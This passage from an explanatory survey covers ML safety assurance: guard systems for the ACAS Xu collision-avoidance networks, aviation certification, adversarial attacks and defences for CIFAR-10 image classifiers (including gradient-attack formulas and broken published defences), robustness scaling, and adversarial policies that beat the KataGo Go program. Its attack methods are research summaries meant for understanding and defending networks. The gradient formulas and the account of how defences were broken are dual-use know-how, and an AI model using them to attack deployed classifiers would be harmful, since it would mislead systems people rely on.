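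To build the list, Christensen and colleagues ran the networks on every entry in the original tables. They used two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu, one that recommends turns and another that recommends climbing or descending:

| | Turns | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the networks were right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
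| Size of the list of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both combinations give exactly the same advice as the original tables for every listed input. A worse network would need a longer list, but the combination would still be correct. In the system for climbing and descending, just over 2% of the inputs account for more than 99% of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes). On a workstation, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the aircraft needs only about one answer a second.

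The guarantee applies only to the points in the table. For any situation between them, the system rounds to the nearest point, and no proof covers the effect of that rounding. The system for turns also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of ACAS Xu would require about 10,000 times as many points for each network. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that an aircraft following the table's advice will avoid a collision.

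A Safety Net requires a complete list of correct answers, which ACAS Xu had from the start but most neural networks lack. Simplex needs only a boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, because its guard doesn't check whether the network's command was the best choice.

### What aviation authorities require

Aviation standards grade software by the consequences of its failure, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that some machine-learning systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, can meet conventional requirements up to level C. The usual methods are not enough for levels A and B. Christensen and colleagues cite a review that found no single method sufficient at every level. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions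 on the design each met only some of the requirements.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, published the second edition of its concept paper in April 2024, with guidance on systems that assist people or work with them. EASA asks developers to estimate how well a network will perform on new inputs, but acknowledges that the available statistical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets this requirement because it has no errors on the listed inputs, but a regulator would still have to accept that argument.

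EASA has since proposed a third edition, which extends the guidance to advanced automation that may operate without a person present and also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A separate EASA proposal, NPA 2025-07, deals with the trustworthiness of AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration has concentrated on individual applications and plans to develop broader standards from them.

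The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing aircraft systems with machine learning. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025 and then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, though EUROCAE's own page gave a target of 31 December 2026. Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming in 2026.

The standards organisation ASTM has a document, F3269, on guards that use monitors and backup functions to limit what a complex aircraft function can do. These guards still need their own evidence of safety, but engineers can gather much of it with the methods they already use for conventional software.

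### When a guard cannot tell what is safe

The guard in the car example could measure its distance from danger, rely on its sensors and stop in time. The main objection to guards is that many systems don't allow all three. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a self-driving car has to recognise a pedestrian before it can calculate a braking distance. If the guard needs a neural network to recognise the pedestrian, it has the same problem as the system it is guarding. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who argue for relying on AI components as little as possible, accept that this limits the use of guards.

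Engineers can partly answer the objection by changing the task. A slower car can recover from more states, because halving its speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. A longer-range sensor gives a guard more time to act. In one of Bak and Tran's near collisions, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. They suggested that a longer range might have prevented the near collision.

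A guard can also protect against some dangers and not others. A radar can measure the distance to an object without identifying it, so a simple controller can brake for anything large enough for the radar to detect. The controller will sometimes brake for a harmless object and won't stop the car from breaking a traffic rule. But its protection against collisions with detectable objects does not depend on the network's output.

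This reply is much weaker for systems whose mistakes can't be measured physically. Zhao and colleagues describe a version of Simplex for classifiers, in which a simpler classifier, possibly a small neural network, takes over when the main one has low confidence. A separate instrument can check the distance from a wall, but confidence is itself an output of the main classifier. If the main classifier is confidently wrong, the simpler one never takes over. The two classifiers may also fail on the same inputs, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

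## Image classifiers under attack

A guard usually cannot tell whether a network has recognised a photograph correctly, so researchers have tried to make the networks harder to fool. Many measure progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs that each show one of ten kinds of thing, such as a dog, a truck or a frog. Networks are trained on 50,000 of the photographs and tested on the other 10,000. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every network, an ordinary network gets 94.78% of the test photographs right, but none after an attacker has slightly altered them. The best defended network on the leaderboard gets 73.71% right under attack.

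### Computing an adversarial example

To reduce a network's error, or loss, a training program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual rule lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses all of that allowance in a single step:

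x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the photograph, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and ε the limit of 8. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each of the 3,072 numbers, and the sign function keeps only whether the entry is positive or negative. The attacker therefore moves every number by 8, up or down, whichever increases the loss.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose that each of the 3,072 changes shifts the network's score by 0.001, up or down, and that a total shift of 1 would change the answer. If the attacker chooses every direction correctly, the total shift is about 3. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is only about 0.055, which is 0.001 times the square root of 3,072. Random noise of the same size would almost never change the answer, so good performance on noisy photographs is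 little evidence that a network will withstand an attack.

Real networks are not this regular, and the best direction can change along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the limit, takes many small steps of size α, and recalculates the gradient after each one:

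xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

If a number has moved more than 8 from its original value, the clip function reduces the change to 8. An attacker needs the network's weights to calculate the gradient exactly. Without them, he can alter photographs to fool a network of his own and then try them on the target, since photographs that fool one network often fool others.

### Adversarial training

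Mądry and colleagues trained networks to do well on the worst photographs an attacker could produce. They expressed this goal as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that maximizes the loss, and in the outer part, the trainer looks for weights that keep this maximum low. If the maximum loss is close to zero, the network is safe against every allowed change, whichever method the attacker uses to find one.

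On CIFAR-10, one step of the training works like this:

1. The program takes a batch of training photographs and shifts each number randomly by up to 8.
2. It attacks the current network with seven steps of size 2, clipping after each step.
3. It runs the network on the altered photographs and compares the outputs with the original labels.
4. It shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on the altered photographs.

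For example, a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random shift takes it to 117 and the gradient points upwards every time, it moves to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then reaches the limit of 128 and stays there. The next time this photograph comes up, the weights have changed, so the program has to attack it again. With the ten-step attack that later became common, this makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

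The method works only if the attack in step 2 comes close to the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues could not prove that it does, because the loss has many separate peaks within the limit. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several photographs and found that the peaks all had similar heights. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. This is weaker evidence than Reluplex's proofs, which covered every input in a range, but Reluplex worked on much smaller networks.

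Training a network against a weak attack can make it seem more robust than it is. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against large changes made by the single-step method, the networks learned to handle those changes but had no resistance to the stronger attack.

Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. After ordinary training, the same design classified 95.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, did much better under attack, with 89.3% accuracy against their strongest one.

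### How published defences failed

Adversarial training was slow and still left more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs misclassified, so other researchers proposed alternatives. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out papers that claimed mathematical proofs and papers that claimed protection only against attackers without access to the model's weights.

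Athalye and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Seven of the nine defences they tested depended on obscuring the gradient, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. They could not reduce the robustness of the other two, both forms of adversarial training, below what had been claimed.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original tests | Accuracy under attack by Athalye and colleagues |
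|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (divides brightness into steps) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (redraws the photograph to look more typical) | 46% | 9% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 45.8% | 47% |

The defences had passed their original tests mainly because they left no useful gradient for the attacks to follow. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero. Altered photographs that fool the network still exist, but a zero gradient gives the attack no direction in which to search for them. The defence's designers had written their own attack for this case, but it was too weak. Athalye and colleagues ran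 the defence normally to get the network's output, but replaced the encoding's abrupt steps with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient.

The designers of the random resizing defence tested it with attacks on a few fixed random choices and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step. The resulting photographs fooled the network even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

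Cryptographers also assume that an attacker knows the method, but a cipher has a secret key as well. Random resizing is a poor substitute for a key because one altered photograph can fool the network for almost every random choice, whereas a guessed key is useless unless it is exactly right.

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs that a test is unreliable. These include a single-step attack that does better than one with many steps, an attacker without the weights who does better than one who has them, and an attacker who sometimes fails despite being allowed to change the pixels without limit. Mądry and colleagues had already criticised an earlier paper for a result of this kind. It reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 70% of the brightness range, even though an attacker who can change each pixel by just over half the range can turn any photograph plain grey.

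By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences to represent a range of ideas, and broke all 13. They reported results for every defence they had selected at the start, so they did not leave out any that withstood the attacks. Most of the defences added no robustness. The designers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

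The original tests were adaptive but incomplete. Some designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that could be high even when the network answered correctly. Several combined their method with adversarial training but trained against a weak attack, which often made the network less robust than adversarial training alone.

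In every case, Tramèr and colleagues' attack was simpler than the attack in the defence's original paper. A complicated defence often depended on only one or two of its parts, and attacking those was enough to break it. The other parts made the defence harder to test without making it much harder to break, which supports Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms simple. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that each new defence needs its own attack.

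Adversarial training has held up better than other defences. RobustBench now lists Mądry's network at 44.04% accuracy under attack, less than two points below the 2017 figure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also describes adversarial training as still robust in experiments, but says it becomes harder to use as models grow and doesn't carry over well to other types of attack. The paper found no single defence that is practical for large systems, has a mathematical guarantee and protects against the range of attacks that matter in use.

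### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no adjustment for each network. A network gets credit for a photograph only if all four attacks fail. The resulting score is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the record of 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) reported that their network was still first on the leaderboard. MeanSparse, a modification that removes small variations in the signals inside an already trained network, had seemed to raise the record network's score to 75.28%. But an attack that used Athalye and colleagues' substitution method reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the result without MeanSparse. The same happened to another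 network, which scored 71.07% without MeanSparse, 72.08% with it at first, and 68.94% with it under the stronger attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the record-setting network on 300 million artificial photographs from image generators, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller networks to estimate how robustness depends on the size of the network and on the number and quality of the photographs. From these results they extrapolated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. An extrapolation that far is very uncertain, and a better training method could change it, but it suggests that more computing alone is an impractical solution.

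Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. The record network classifies 93.68% of them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best published accuracy for a network without adversarial training at 99.5%. In 1,000 unaltered photographs, the record network would make about 63 mistakes and the best network without adversarial training about 5.

Part of this difference comes from the design of the networks. Undefended networks similar to the record network reach about 95–96%, so adversarial training may have lowered its accuracy by only about two points. Bunzel found a larger average drop, 7.59 points, when comparing 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones of the same or a related design. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, the ten most robust networks averaged 77.94% on unaltered photographs, 13 points below the best ordinary network.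 Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how likely an attack is.

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested three people, all members of the research team. The three looked at the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled the record network. If we assume they would have recognised all the others, their average accuracy was 90.46%. This comparison favours people, because the attack altered the photographs specifically to fool the network.

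Some of the mistakes were reasonable. In 727 of the photographs, the labelled object was no longer clearly visible, and some of these clearly showed something else. An attack on a robust network can change what a photograph shows even when no pixel value changes by more than 8. The real requirement is that the alteration must not change what the photograph shows, but nobody can write that down as a specification, so the limit is used instead. Without those 727 photographs, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the faulty photographs partly explain why neither reaches 100%, but they don't explain why the network does worse than people.

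### Small networks and robust ones

For machines, simplicity mostly means having few parts. A neural network can be simple in at least three ways. It can have few parameters (weights), it can behave smoothly, so that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, or it can work in a way that people understand. A network can be simple in one of these ways without the others.

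Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of size by starting with a tiny network for recognising handwritten digits and repeatedly doubling it. Small networks could learn to recognise digits from ordinary images, but when trained against the strong attack, the smallest gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks learned to resist the attack, and the loss on attacked images kept falling as the networks grew.

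They explained this geometrically, treating each image as a point on a sheet of paper, with a line that separates the threes from the eights. A straight line may separate the points. But a robust network has to give the same answer for every allowed alteration of an image, so the line must also stay outside a small square around each point. If the squares lie close together, the line has to wind between them, and a network needs more parameters to represent a winding line.

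RobustBench includes three networks of different sizes from one 2021 study, all trained with 100 million extra artificial photographs:

| Layers | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| 28 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 70 | 88.74% | 66.10% |

From the smallest network to the largest, accuracy under attack rises by 7.6 points, while ordinary accuracy rises by only 1.4. Ordinary accuracy alone could therefore make the smallest network look nearly as good as the largest.

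A smaller network can be a better choice than a larger one because the same amount of computing allows more training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters with the same amount of computing as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

Small networks are also easier to check. RobustBench lists a five-layer network from 2020 whose designers proved that it classifies 32.24% of the test photographs correctly under every allowed change. It classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robustness must lie between these two figures. There is no such proof for the record network, and a better attack could lower its 73.71% by an unknown amount. But the five-layer network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly, too few for most uses.

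### A theorem on size and smoothness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a mathematical reason why smooth networks may have to be large. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever its output is above 0, and its output for a certain photograph is 1. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, an attacker has to alter the photograph by a distance of at least 0.5 to change the answer. If the constant is 50, a distance of 0.02 might be enough.

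Take n training examples that each consist of d numbers, with labels that are partly random. Bubeck and Sellke proved that if a network with p parameters fits the examples so closely that it has also fitted some of the randomness, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

√(nd / p)

To keep the constant near 1, p has to be about n × d. Fitting the examples without requiring smoothness takes only about n parameters.

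CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 numbers each, so n × d is about 150 million. The formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 55 with 50,000 parameters, about 10 with 1.5 million, and about 1 with 150 million. These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

The proof compares how hard the labels are to fit with how many functions the network can represent. If the inputs have many dimensions and are suitably spread out, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. Then any one function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n of them with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².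 Solving for L gives the formula above.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, the weights are not extremely large, and the network's output changes gradually as the weights change. Second, the labels contain some randomness. Third, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of several groups that each have it. Real photographs might not fit either description. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concluded that for more general inputs, about n parameters may be enough.

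Even if the assumptions hold, d may be much smaller than the number of pixels, because most arrangements of pixels don't look like photographs of anything. Bubeck and Sellke cited estimates that the handwritten digits of MNIST vary in slightly more than 10 independent ways, although each image has 784 pixels. Using values of d between 15 and 150, they predicted that a robust MNIST network needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison "highly speculative" and noted that the theorem measures distance differently from the experiments, which limited the change to each pixel.

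The theorem applies only to networks that fit their training examples more closely than the randomness in the labels should allow. Stopping training earlier avoids the theorem's conclusion, but training a large network and then copying its behaviour into a small one does not. One of the best CIFAR-10 networks has 79 million parameters and keeps 71.59% accuracy under attack, even though it was trained on 300 million photographs, which makes n × d about 900 billion. This is consistent with the theorem if the network fits its training photographs less closely than the theorem requires, but in that case the theorem sets no minimum size for it.

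Having enough parameters doesn't make a network robust either. Bubeck and Sellke showed that about n × d parameters can be enough for a smooth fit by describing a function that stores every training example and places a smooth bump at each one, as high as that example's label. The function is smooth and fits the training data perfectly, but its output is zero for any new photograph that isn't close to a stored one.

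The original theorem used squared error. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work has extended it to measures of error commonly used to train classifiers. The theorem therefore gives a fairly general reason to expect a conflict between having few parameters and behaving smoothly in a network that fits noisy labels closely.

### Sparse and compressed networks

Engineers often prune a trained network, removing some of its weights to compress it. HYDRA, a pruning method from 2020, produced a network that RobustBench lists at 57.14% accuracy under attack and 88.98% on unaltered photographs. An unpruned 2019 network of the same design scores 59.53% and 89.69%. The two may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a network can lose some of its weights and keep most of its robustness. This supports simplicity in the sense of fewer parameters, mainly because a smaller network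 needs less computation, but it does not show that removing weights makes a network harder to fool.

Other methods keep all the weights but make the network's activity sparse, so that only some units respond to any given photograph. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the network much less smooth, because a tiny change in the photograph can alter which outputs are largest and make the final answer jump. The defence's designers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless to an attacker. RobustBench now lists one such network at 7.40% accuracy under attack, down from the 18.50% first measured with AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a different network, which combined the defence with adversarial training, to 0.16%.

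Sparsity has had more success in making networks easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task, and called what remained a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. To check that they had found the right parts, the researchers also removed only the circuit from the full model, which then did the task much worse.

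A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explainable role, far more than in ordinary models, where one weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each.

This kind of simplicity makes a model easier to understand, and it is closest to what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted when they recommended programs small enough to inspect line by line. But a circuit that is easy to read can still be easy to fool, just as a short program can contain an obvious flaw. Ordinary models, whose weights are mostly nonzero, also remain difficult to inspect this way. The OpenAI researchers have tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with added layers that translate between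 their internal signals.

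## Go programs and repeated repair

In Go, it is easy to tell whether an attack has worked, because the rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and an attacker can only make legal moves. An attack on a photograph can change what the picture shows, so it is sometimes unclear whether the network has made a mistake. The best Go programs also play far better than any person, while the best defended image classifier still does worse than people. Yet in 2022 researchers trained a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, although amateurs could beat the attacking program. KataGo's developer and the researchers then tried several repairs. The repaired programs resisted the old attacks but lost to newly trained attackers.

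### Why KataGo should have been hard to attack

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Given a position, KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead, using the network to choose which continuations to examine, and plays better the more positions it searches. It learned by playing against itself, which resembles adversarial training because its opponent is always as strong as it is. In an idealized form, this kind of training leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, explained in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning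 Systems* (2023) that it chose Go because it expected the programs' training and search to make them unusually hard to exploit.

Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly, so every program must have some weakness. The important question is how much computing an attacker needs to find one. A copy of KataGo would beat KataGo half the time, so beating it with an attacker that took as much computing to train would prove little.

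### Training the attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires gray-box access, which means the attacker can run the network on any position but cannot see its weights. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first played an early version. As its win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions and then to KataGo with deeper search.

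The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search. Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a simple rule that barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. Like a guard on a controller, the rule worked because people could state exactly when the action was dangerous.

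They then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. It took about 2,200 GPU-days, meaning days of work by one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of KataGo's own training by their estimate and 10% by a later one. The new attacker also beat KataGo without the rule:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
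| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and the attacker searched only 600. Deeper search helps but is not a practical solution, because searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

### The ring

The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of KataGo's stones, then gradually surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

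David Wu, KataGo's developer, argued in a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the closed ring itself causes the error. In many such positions, KataGo evaluates the position correctly once someone edits the board to break the ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*. He also won after giving a KataGo program a nine-stone head start, which is enough for a human professional to expect to beat any opponent.

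Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs trained separately from KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary opponents want to play well, so they had little reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs.

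### Training on known attacks

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo searching just 32 positions per move. Under the 3/n rule, its true win rate was probably no more than 6%, but this limit applies only to that attacker. After about 1,150 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

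Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs of their own:

| Repaired program | Old attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | New attacker's computing compared with the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 positions per move, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
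| KataGo of May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | 3% at 4,096 | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| New program with a different architecture | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

Another attacker found a weakness in the December 2023 network unrelated to rings. The attacker led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, apparently predicting that it could capture one back. But the recapture would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but far fewer when KataGo searched deeply.

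In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the attack with the two stones won none of 200 games and the ring attack won only 3% of its games. Tseng and colleagues then took the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build larger rings and beat the repaired program in most games. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt.

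### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Wu could add only attacks that someone had already found, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. In each of nine rounds, they retrained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its general skill. The final version was still superhuman but slightly weaker than the original KataGo, which beat it in 66% of games.

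In every round, KataGo soon beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time when it searched 256 positions per move, and it stayed strong against earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker, which no version of KataGo had trained against, still won 59% of games against the final version. All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and inner shape in ways that would hardly matter to a person.

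Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate versions. These won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% and 5% when it searched 4,096. The ninth attacker's results show that deeper search did not solve the problem, though testers who had tried only these two might have concluded that it did.

It is also hard to tell whether an attacker has stopped improving for good. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. When an attacker's progress stalls during training, the defence may be sound, or the attacker may need more time or a different starting point.

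### A different architecture

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to evaluate groups by a local method that fails on large ones. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, in which every layer can combine information from the whole board. The program reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

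The original attacker, which had never played this program, still won 2.5% of games against it. A retrained attacker won 78%, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move, which shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The attacker used more than four times as much computing in total as the program, because the program had trained only briefly. The result therefore doesn't show that the attack needed little computing compared with its target.

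The program also misjudged a ring on a small 11 × 11 board. Black was winning, but the program gave White an average chance of winning of about 80%. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. As the program trained, it became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

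Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and reduced an attacking program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The repairs to KataGo did even better against old attackers, so a newly trained attacker would be a more demanding test.

### What repeated repair achieved

The repairs increased the compute needed for a strong attack. The original attacker needed about 2,200 GPU-days of training to win 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. The ninth attacker in the automated process won 59% after about 7,300 GPU-days, including all the training it built on. But starting from an existing attack can take much less additional compute, as with the larger rings, which took 293 GPU-days.

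Finding attacks took about 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 5,114 GPU-days training attackers and 282 retraining KataGo. Defenders who want to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them need compute for both, and, as with ciphers, the fixes help much less if many weaknesses remain.

### A missing concept or too few attacks

One explanation is that the networks never learned how a ring affects a group's safety, and learned from each repair only to recognise certain rings. Rings differ in size, number of liberties and whether the group inside can survive, and these features combine in a huge number of ways. A person who understands one ring attack can defend against nearly all of them, but KataGo's networks did not generalise like this even after training on many examples. An amateur would virtually always have avoided the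 decisive mistake in each of the attacks that Tseng and colleagues found. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* similarly attributes much of the vulnerability of current systems to incompetence, noting that KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting.

The ninth attacker's results also support this explanation. The attacker had trained only against the program from the nine rounds, but it also won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. The two programs had been through different repairs but still shared a weakness.

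Another explanation is that the training didn't include enough different attacks. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy", and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. Nine rounds may be too few, especially since each attacker started from the previous one and kept finding rings. Wu also used attack positions in well under 1% of KataGo's practice games. One new attacker always built nearly the same shape inside its ring, which suggests that the earlier repairs had left it fewer weaknesses to exploit.

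The two explanations are compatible, because a network might learn the general idea once it has seen enough varied examples. One could test this by training a network on many kinds of ring, then letting a new attacker search for others. If the compute needed for an attack kept rising until no attacker had that much, more rounds would be enough in practice. So far, the compute needed has risen, but attackers can still obtain it. The evidence so far favours the first explanation for the networks that have been attacked, but it doesn't show that the method must fail.

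Tseng and colleagues suggested reducing the computation needed to train attackers, so that defenders could use many more of them, or training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of only itself. They also proposed updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, so that the attacker would no longer have unlimited practice against a fixed opponent, as every attacker in these studies did.

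Later research has not settled the question. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence of the limits of self-trained programs. It analyses 83 problems solved by programs that check every relevant reply within a limited area of the board to prove whether a group of stones can survive. Such proofs could give a network reliable answers to learn from, but a ring of stones can cover much of the board, so analysing one probably takes a lot of computation.

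In May 2024, KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. No one appears to have published a study of new attackers trained against these networks, so it is unclear whether they are also vulnerable.

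## Groups of networks that vote

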